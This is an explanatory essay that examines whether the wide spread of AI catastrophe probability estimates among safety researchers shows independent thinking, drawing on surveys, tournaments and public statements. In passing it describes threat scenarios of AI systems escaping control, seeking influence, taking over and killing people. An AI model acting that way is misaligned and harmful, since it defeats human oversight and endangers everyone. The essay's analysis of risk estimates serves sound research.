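# The spread of AI catastrophe estimates among AI safety researchers, and what it shows about conformity

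## What the estimates are and what their spread is asked to prove

AI safety researchers often state a probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. These AI risk estimates, nicknamed p(doom) for "probability of doom", range from under one percent to near certainty. Some people take this spread as evidence that researchers in the field think independently. Whether it is good evidence depends on what the numbers represent, how one measures the distance between them, and what they would look like if researchers were conforming.

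### The estimate and the people who give it

Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, because no AI has yet caused one. An estimate instead expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives 10% regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Some people multiply a chain of smaller guesses, such as whether anyone will build systems that could cause a catastrophe, whether those systems will escape control, and whether the damage will be permanent. Others go straight to a figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given his own figure while remarking that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

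One reason to state a number is that two people can both call the risk "serious" while one has 2% in mind and the other 60%. A number also lets people compare AI with other dangers when choosing a career or arguing for a law. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear the same odds from an aircraft maker's head of safety. If 10% sometimes means little more than "I can't rule it out", two people who both give 10% may agree less than it seems.

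Many of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) complained that asking for a probability of AI catastrophe was unhelpful, and many had low confidence in their own answers. The online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that people use the term for different events, and that a high p(doom) has become a signal of belonging to the subculture that worries about AI. Its author calls the essay "complete speculation" informed by arguments on Twitter, so it is weak evidence that such signalling happens. If such signalling does happen, it would raise some estimates and not others, so conformity would be a cause of the spread.

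The idea of an existential catastrophe comes from philosophy, where Nick Bostrom defined it as either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. McLean's interviewees most often had in mind Toby Ord's shorter version, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires everyone to die. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, imagined AI systems running the world economy while humans live on in something like a wildlife preserve, saying, "We get Australia." Because the definitions don't settle what "potential" means or how much of it must be lost, survey questions differ, and Greaves compares several ways of making the idea precise in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

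AI safety researchers work on making advanced AI safe, through technical research or research on strategy and governance. Surveys define the group differently. Bensinger (2021), in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, surveyed people at a few organisations who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work, and let them mark their work as technical safety research, governance or strategy, or both. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sorted respondents by current job, which separated safety researchers from academics and industry engineers, but most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

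The distinction between AI safety researchers and AI researchers in general matters because people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. McLean acknowledges that everyone interviewed already accepted AI as an existential risk to some degree. Field illustrates how widely experts disagree with Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher whose estimate is close to certainty, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose estimate is close to zero. LeCun is not a safety researcher, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how freely safety researchers disagree with each other.

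### Impressions, deference and conformity

A woman planning a picnic looks at the sky and puts the chance of rain at 30%. Her neighbour, a farmer with a good record on the weather, says 80%, and she settles on 60%. The 30% is her independent impression, the estimate she would give on her own reasoning, leaving aside what others believe. The 60% is her all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. Deference is the move from the first towards the estimate of someone she thinks knows better. If the farmer had pointed out that the wind had turned, and she had found that persuasive, the wind would count towards her independent impression, but the mere fact that the farmer expects rain would not.

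*Independent impression*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online encyclopedia, traces the concept to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who regretted the lack of an accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. The economist Robin Hanson later asked whether someone who has just looked something up, or who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, holds an impression of their own or a belief taken from someone else. The same question applies to a researcher who read a colleague's estimate years ago and has forgotten where their own came from.

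Conformity is harder to define, because psychologists use the word broadly. *Moral conformity in a digital world* defines it as changing a belief or behaviour to match the majority, and takes two motives from the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard: people want the group's approval, or they lack knowledge and trust the group to have read the situation correctly. Under that definition, much sensible deference counts as conformity. Testing whether a field thinks well requires a narrower definition: moving a belief or a stated number towards the group's because it is the group's, by more than the evidence in others' opinions warrants. The picnicker conforms in this sense if she says 80% so as not to look foolish. She also conforms if ten neighbours tell her 80% and she adopts their figure as if it came from ten separate forecasts, though she knows they all just asked the same farmer.

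Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which one unsuspecting subject judges the length of lines in a group with five actors. Subjects erred 33% of the time, and still 25% when they were paid for right answers. With political statements in place of lines, the conformity rate was 38%. An opinion about AI catastrophe is more like the political statements than the lines, since it can't be checked by measuring. But the subjects faced pressure in a single session, and safety researchers have had years to think. The experiment is a reason to look for conformity in the field, but it doesn't show that conformity exists there.

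### Two scales of spread

From 1% to 2% is one percentage point, and so is the step from 50% to 51%. Yet the first step roughly doubles the odds, from 1 in 99 to 2 in 98, while the second barely changes them, from 50:50 to 51:49. The log-odds scale captures the difference. For a probability p,

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. The step from 1% to 2% covers 0.70 on this scale and the step from 50% to 51% covers 0.04, about a seventeenth as much.

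| Two estimates | Distance in percentage points | Odds multiply by | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| 50% and 51% | 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 11 | 2.40 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

Logarithms are useful here because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence to get the new odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence moves every estimate by the same distance. Evidence strong enough to double the odds takes one person from 1% to 2%, another from 50% to 67% and a third from 90% to 95%. All three have responded identically, although the second seems to have reacted far more than the others when the changes are measured in percentage points.

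The last two rows of the table show that the choice of scale can change which pair of people is further apart. Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. Log-odds are better for measuring how differently two people have read the evidence, but they are less meaningful at very low probabilities. On that scale, 0.01% and 0.001% are as far apart as 1% and about 9%, though hardly anyone can tell by introspection which of the two smaller numbers they believe. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% can't be placed on the scale, because their log-odds are infinite.

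Surveys often report three summary figures. The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are sorted from lowest to highest. The interquartile range runs from the estimate a quarter of the way up that list to the one three quarters of the way up, so it spans the middle half of the group. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and a few extreme answers can make it much larger.

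### The inference and the replies to it

The case for reading the spread as evidence of independence starts from the idea that people who conform move towards the group, so a group of conformists ends up close together. AI safety researchers instead disagree by amounts that rounding or loose wording could hardly produce, on the question that matters most to their work. The case also rests on their disagreeing under their own names, where a dissenter has the most to lose. Hubinger's figure appeared weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, alongside the statement that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. McLean went looking for the community's standard views and met more opposition to them than expected.

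As a strict deduction that fails, but its defenders don't need a deduction. They can say that a wide spread is more likely in an independent field than in a conforming one, and so counts in favour of independence. Bayes' rule again gives the amount:

odds of independence after seeing the spread = odds before × P(wide spread if independent) / P(wide spread if conforming)

Suppose an independent field would show a wide spread of estimates nine times in ten. If a conforming field would show one only one time in ten, seeing a wide spread multiplies the odds of independence by nine. If a conforming field would show one six times in ten, seeing it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often a conforming field would also show a wide spread.

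It also matters whether people gave all-things-considered estimates or estimates from their own reasoning. A commenter on Bensinger's results found the wide spread surprising and predicted that all-things-considered estimates would be closer together. McLean asked interviewees to defer to others as little as they could. Even if such answers vary widely, the same people may defer heavily when they choose what to work on.

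Three replies give reasons to think that a conforming field could well show a wide spread. One is that people can disagree on a number while sharing the framing behind it. If ten people measure a table with the same stretched tape, their readings will differ a little, and every reading will be too short. Write each researcher's estimate, in log-odds, as

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

where t is the estimate that the evidence supports, b is an error common to everyone and eᵢ is that researcher's own error. The difference between any two researchers is eᵢ − eⱼ. The shared error b has dropped out, so the spread is the same whether b is zero or enormous. Averaging doesn't help either: as Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, explain, pooling estimates cancels errors only where they are uncorrelated. A shared error need not come from conformity, since everyone may have learned from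 the same misleading evidence. But if conformity has shaped the framing, the spread of the numbers won't reveal it.

Another reply is that people may conform to their own camp, a set of researchers with similar estimates and a common workplace, social circle or outlook. If everyone in one camp says 5% because their colleagues do, and everyone in another says 60% for the same reason, the field as a whole shows a wide spread and contains no independent thinkers. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, built a mathematical model in which this sort of division can last. Their simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two actions, A and B, one of which really works better, and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. Each scientist scores action A as

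k(a − b) + believed success rate of A

where a and b now count the neighbours who last chose A and B, and k sets how much the scientist cares about matching them. Take a scientist who believes that B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, with k at 0.03 and five neighbours all choosing A. A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.40, so the scientist goes on choosing A while believing B to be better, and produces no new evidence about B. On some networks the simulated community settled into stable polarization, in belief as well as action. These scientists pick between two actions and do not announce probabilities, so the model proves only that pressure to conform can keep a community divided. Whether AI safety has camps of this kind is a question for data.

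The remaining reply is that people may borrow their numbers. A newcomer who has read one researcher's 5% and another's 50% may start from whichever seems more sensible and adjust it a little. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of a number seen beforehand. An information cascade occurs when later people follow earlier public judgments and add little information of their own. If forty people each adjust one of three published figures, they will produce forty different answers, spread about as widely as the original three but containing little more independent judgment. Bensinger warned that the forum discussion before the survey might have anchored some respondents, and that others might have leaned towards the surveyor's own high estimate. Four of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that many in the movement do not think enough for themselves, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen,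 suspected that lots of people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Asking such people for their independent impression does not solve this, because they will report the borrowed number as their own.

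## How far the estimates range

The most recent figures for senior people in the field date from February 2026. They come from a survey that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran before its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and neighbouring fields. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, a mean of 34%, and the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second cluster ran from 50% upwards, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

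In percentage points, this is a lot of disagreement. The standard deviation was 24 points, compared with about 29 for numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. In log-odds, the middle half of the estimates spans 1.8, so the odds at its upper end are about six times those at its lower end. The full range is 5.9.

Nobody in the group answered below 5%, so the common claim that estimates run from under 1% to near certainty is true only if people outside the group are counted too. It's not very likely that the 59 answers missed the optimists by chance. If one in twenty attendees put the risk below 5%, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The 59 were volunteers, not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide to how rare such optimists are at these meetings.

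### Earlier surveys of safety researchers

In May 2021, Bensinger surveyed a similar population with broader questions. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports that about 117 people received the survey, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, and that 44 replied (38%). Both questions asked how likely it is that the value of the future will turn out "drastically less than it could have been", the first because of too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

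Individual answers to Bensinger's questions ran from about 2% to 98%, or 7.8 in log-odds, a wider range than at the 2026 summit. His questions had no deadline and covered futures in which humanity survives and does well but falls far short of what was possible, so the difference in range doesn't show that the field has since converged. Many respondents also called their own numbers unstable. One gave intervals instead, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second. When one person's uncertainty is nearly as wide as the whole group's range, some of the difference between two colleagues' answers may depend on which number each happened to write that day.

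Bensinger, who knew the field from the inside, had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on something close to the first question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did, which is less agreement than he had expected. If the true share had been 80%, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation, though sceptics may have been more likely to reply.

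In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers how a catastrophe would come about. They wrote to 135 people in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how probable each of these scenarios was:

- a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world;
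- many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically;
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans;
- someone misuses AI on purpose;
- something else happens.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual estimates varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues calculated the average distance if respondents were completely divided, in six equal groups each certain of a different scenario. A sixth of the answers would then be 83 points from the mean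 and the rest 17 points, for an average of about 28. The actual averages were between a third and two thirds of that.

These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was overall. Someone who thinks a catastrophe nearly certain could have filled in the form the same way as someone who puts it at 1%. But the answers do show that in 2020 safety researchers didn't share one story of how a catastrophe would happen, contrary to the objection that they disagree only about the number. The option with the highest median, at 20%, was "something else", and most of the scenarios that respondents described under it had no public write-up. Respondents can't have copied those from a well-known essay, although they may have picked them up in conversation. They were divided even though most had moved in the same direction on one scenario, with 69% having lowered their estimate for the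 single hostile system since they joined the field.

### AI researchers in general

In the largest survey with a comparable question, half of the AI researchers asked put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or less. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote in October 2023 to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (15%). The 1,321 people asked about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median, which suggests a long tail of high answers, and 47% of this group said 10% or more. The median was 10% for a version of the question about losing control of AI and 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years.

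The lowest answer at the 2026 summit was the same as the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. More than two years of AI progress separate the surveys, which may explain some of the gap. But the typical AI researcher's view had been steady until then. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task. The median was 5% in all three years, though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

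Grace's research group ran another round of its survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, lists the results as "coming soon", and researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in March 2026. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could reasonably hold that policy view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 60%.

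Asking people for a probability of catastrophe also prompts them to think about catastrophe. A University College London team instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not the main answer, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

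### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the only source with more than a few estimates far below one percent. The participants included 88 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in short-term forecasting tournaments), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. They received background material on each question, including any earlier expert estimates, and tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers.

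The superforecasters' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Grace and colleagues, who summarise the results, give medians of 3% for the AI specialists, 2% for the nuclear and biological specialists and 4.75% for the general existential risk experts. These medians are uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists runs from 0.49% to 10%, so we can't conclude that the three kinds of expert differ. The superforecasters' interval is lower, from 0.10% to 0.75%, and overlaps the AI specialists' only between 0.49% and 0.75%.

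| Median probability of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, according to superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| From AI, according to AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| From nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

These medians hide most of the disagreement. The highest superforecaster estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, a range of eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Apart from two outliers, the AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, or about three orders of magnitude. Estimates from the 15 existential risk experts, the people in the tournament most like AI safety researchers, varied by only one or two orders of magnitude, with no real outliers. For extinction by 2030, however, the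 AI specialists' estimates covered something like ten orders of magnitude.

The experts' narrower spread does not by itself establish conformity. Estimates cannot exceed 100%, which is only about 21 times the experts' median of 4.75% but 263 times a median of 0.38%. Fifteen people will also usually give fewer extreme answers than 88. But low estimates have no comparable limit, and none of the 15 experts came anywhere near one in a million.

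Nuclear war is a useful comparison because people have studied it for much longer. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear extinction by 2100 clustered very roughly around one in a thousand, though one person put it at one in a trillion. These estimates differed by orders of magnitude, but somewhat less than those for AI. The nuclear specialists disagreed slightly more about nuclear risk than about AI, but there were only 14 of them. So a large part of the spread in AI estimates probably comes from the difficulty of putting a number on any unlikely event that has never occurred, rather than from AI in particular.

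Whether the safety leaders at the 2026 summit disagree more or less than the tournament's participants did depends on the scale. Taking superforecasters and specialists together, and again leaving out the zeros, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. That is a spread of 37 percentage points, against 90 for the full range at the summit, but in log-odds it is 13.3, against 5.9. Log-odds are better for comparing how people have read the evidence, and on that scale the safety leaders are the more uniform group. The two groups answered different questions, since the tournament asked only about extinction, but a change of definition is unlikely to account for a gap of that size in log-odds.

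### Estimates people put their names to

The widest ranges come from lists of well-known people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a typical list, which gives eleven people's estimates without dates or time limits. The highest are from Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI (above 95%) and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (above 80%). The lowest is Yann LeCun's, at less than 0.01%, and nobody else on the list is below 10%. Removing LeCun, who is not a safety researcher, shortens the range by only 10 of its 100 percentage points but by 7 of its 16 units of log-odds. LeCun has declined to give an exact figure and has said only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid, so the figure on the list is someone else's conversion of that remark.

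Safety researchers' statements are more informative when given with the event and the deadline. Several date from September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation set off a public argument about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who finds the fears exaggerated, includes the statements by Hubinger, Irving and Williams. Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The two older statements are worded as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

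| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | above 10% | human extinction | within a decade |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | none given |
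| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none given |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | 2026 | about 35% | AI takeover | within ten years |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | none given |

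Some of these estimates are closer than they look. Shlegeris's 35% is more than three times Hubinger's 10%, but it refers to AI systems taking control, which people might survive. Shlegeris mostly agrees with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a 35% chance of takeover means about a 9% chance of extinction. Williams's 70% needs a similar correction, because it assumes that governments and companies do nothing. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, the overall estimate would be 35% plus half of whatever risk would remain with those measures.

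The differences can also be larger than they look. Irving and Nanda gave no deadline, so Nanda's "at least 10%" might refer to a catastrophe this decade or at any time in the future. It is also a lower limit, so Nanda's actual estimate could be 10% or 50%.

### Who gets into the figures

People who aren't worried about AI seldom go into AI safety, so career choice alone could explain why no one at the summit gave an estimate below 5%. Suppose that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 1% and half at 20%, and that their chance of going into safety work is proportional to their estimate. Twenty worried researchers would join for every unworried one, so 95% of the safety field would say 20% without anyone having influenced anyone else. The lack of low estimates is therefore not evidence of conformity, but it does mean that the range within the safety field leaves out much of the disagreement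 about AI risk.

A smaller choice than a career can also produce this kind of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and their median fell in the 40–60% band. These figures are about twice the median of the safety leaders at the summit. The Harvard question offered bands and included a qualification about AI developing "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers. Still, the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about existential risk, so it was clearly not a representative sample.

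The summit's guest list also drew criticism. One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook, sent them memos by some of the most central figures and then polled them. He or she guessed that the invited circle accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent. The complaint about invitations matters more for the spread, since the one about memos concerned priorities for funding and effort more than the risk estimates. Another critic named MIRI and academic machine learning among the circles that the summit might have missed. MIRI's best-known figure puts the risk above 95% and academics tend to give low estimates, so inviting more people from both would probably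 have widened the range in both directions.

Surveys also miss the views of people who receive them and don't answer. Roughly half of Bensinger's 44 respondents gave 30% or more to the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted. Depending on what the other 73 recipients thought, the share of all 117 who would have said the same could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Two checks suggest the true share isn't near either extreme. People replied at about the same rate whether they had received the survey early or late. And MIRI staff, who might have been more eager to help a colleague, made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 15% of the recipients.

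Because 85% of those invited to the big survey of AI researchers did not respond, arithmetic of this kind rules out almost nothing, and the case for trusting the median has to rest on how the team ran the survey. According to AI Impacts, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered anything finished. The best check is the median among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. They had no particular reason to seek out such a survey, so this is good evidence that worried researchers did not flood the sample. It is weaker evidence about what the 5% means, since people who have hardly considered a question may just pick a small round number. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI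 Impacts, so its picture of what worries researchers is more exposed to bias from who chose to respond.

Public estimates come only from people willing to state a number, a further filter that seems to exclude sceptics most. LeCun gives a comparison with asteroids instead of a number. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a figure. The blog *AI as Normal Technology* has argued against making such forecasts at all. When sceptics do give figures, they can be tiny. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, which would still not have been among the lowest tenth of estimates from the tournament's superforecasters. Some worried researchers avoid numbers too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher,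 on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which could mean 5% or 50%.

People who give a figure under their own name might adjust it towards what sounds respectable. If they adjust it downwards, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* looked for this effect and noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages than Bensinger's. That comparison is weak evidence because it mixes safety researchers with AI researchers in general. The 2026 figures are slightly more comparable and show no obvious gap. The named safety researchers in the table gave between 10% and 70%, while the middle half of the summit's unnamed respondents gave between 14% and 50%.

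## How question wording changes the spread

Two researchers who expect the same future can still give different probabilities of catastrophe, because they read the question differently or because one happened to pick a higher number that day. These differences widen the spread but don't reflect disagreement about the world, so they aren't evidence that researchers think independently. Wording can also narrow the spread by steering people with different beliefs towards the same answer.

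### What counts as a catastrophe

Some insiders who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction, while others, according to Axios, include the collapse of civilisation. Buck Shlegeris's 35% for an AI takeover shrinks to about 9% for extinction, because Shlegeris mostly accepts Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would wipe out humanity 25% of the time. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also guesses that a takeover would on average kill about half of the people now alive, which gives a third figure:

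death of a typical person alive today: 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 18%

A list of estimates could therefore show Shlegeris at 35%, 18% or 9% even if Shlegeris never changed position. The two lower figures are rough inferences, not numbers Shlegeris gave. They also mix time limits, because the takeover has to happen within ten years but extinction can follow up to 300 years later. The 9% is therefore not the chance that humanity dies out in the next decade. Even so, 35% and 9% are 1.7 apart in log-odds, almost as wide a gap as the range spanned by the middle half of answers at the 2026 summit (1.8).

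We can't use Greenblatt's 25% to convert everyone's takeover estimate into an extinction estimate. That figure depends heavily on a guess that AIs in control would probably (85%) care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, which would take a tiny fraction of their resources. A reader who commented on the notes put the probability that they would care at no more than 10–15%. Suppose two people both give takeover a 35% chance, but one thinks extinction would follow 25% of the time and the other 90%. Their disagreement wouldn't show up if someone asked them about takeover, but they would say 9% and 32% if someone asked about extinction.

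Even "extinction" can be interpreted in different ways. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains against their will, but not if they choose to live on as digital copies. "Disempowerment", the other half of the summit's question, is much vaguer. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call humanity disempowered as long as humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like us were around. A third wondered how much control most of us have over our own time today.

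Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" can also be read in different ways. In the discussion of his results, Bensinger said he would count losing a tenth of the galaxies we could reach as drastic, whereas Ord's definition requires that very little of humanity's potential remains. Bensinger thought the threshold seldom matters, because most of the AI failures people worry about would destroy nearly everything. But several respondents said their answers depended on other parts of the wording, and four gave enough detail to measure the effect.

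| Alternative reading | Answer given | Answer under that reading | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out cases where AI simply never becomes capable enough | 50% | about 15% | 1.7 |
| Count AI that disobeys its deployers even where disobedience does no harm | 56% | about 38% | 0.7 |
| Don't call a disaster "unintended" if the deployers didn't care | 96% | about 85% | 1.4 |
| Include safety research done while building the AI | 15% | about 30% | 0.9 |

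The last row is for Bensinger's question about too little technical safety research, and the other rows are for questions about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted. Another respondent was unsure whether to count a future that was great but could have been drastically better, and answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings.

Asking about a different event can also change the gap between groups. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the lead researcher of the 2022 tournament gives the estimates for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The AI specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%, compared with 3% and 0.38% for extinction. The gap is wider for the smaller disaster in percentage points (10, compared with under 3 for extinction) but slightly narrower in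 log-odds (1.9, compared with 2.1).

### Deadlines and conditions

Clarke and colleagues asked the same respondents how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was at any time and within the next 50 years. A team member later reported a median of 10% without the deadline and 5% with it, and means of 23% and 12%. So two people who agree could appear to differ twofold if only one of their estimates has a deadline. But deadlines don't always have this effect. Among AI researchers, the median was 5% whether or not the question mentioned a hundred-year limit.

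Shorter deadlines make forecasters' estimates look closer together in percentage points but further apart in log-odds. For extinction by 2030, the median among the tournament's AI specialists was 200 times that of the superforecasters, a gap of only 0.02 percentage points but 5.3 in log-odds. For extinction by 2100, it was about 8 times as high, a gap of 2.6 percentage points and 2.1 in log-odds.

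Some questions also include an assumption. Marcus Williams gave his 70% estimate assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Such a condition can hide disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 60% without regulation and 10% with it, but one thinks regulation is 80% likely and the other 20%. If asked to assume no regulation, both would say 60%, but without that condition they would say 20% and 50%. They disagree only about politics, but readers can't see this from a list that mixes conditional and unconditional estimates.

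A question's conditions can also affect who answers it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey of AI researchers and declined to take part. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it, complaining that the scenarios left out the mechanism of extinction, the AI's capabilities and the date. If van Erven is right, some of the variation in answers comes from the details respondents had to assume for themselves. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it's important to know whether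 most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover this.

Grace and colleagues tested some effects of wording by giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, so any large difference between versions is unlikely to come from who answered. The median was 5% on the general question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% on the version about losing control of AI. Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be the more probable outcome. The answers differed less than the medians did. The share of respondents giving 10% or more was 47% on the general question and 51% on the version about control, but because people favour round numbers, this was enough to double the median.

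Questions about dates produced larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to beat humans at every task, and others how likely this was within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. Answers to the first format implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. The combined forecast was 2047 for automating all *tasks* but 2116 for automating all *occupations*, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. Wording may not explain all of this second gap, because the people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2050 still requires judging when such machines will arrive, so these effects could carry over into risk estimates with a deadline.

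### Percentages, odds and answer grids

The largest shift between answer formats appeared among members of the public. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. They also saw ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

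The drop for AI is only two percentage points, but in log-odds it is 13.3, the same as the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of the tournament participants' estimates.

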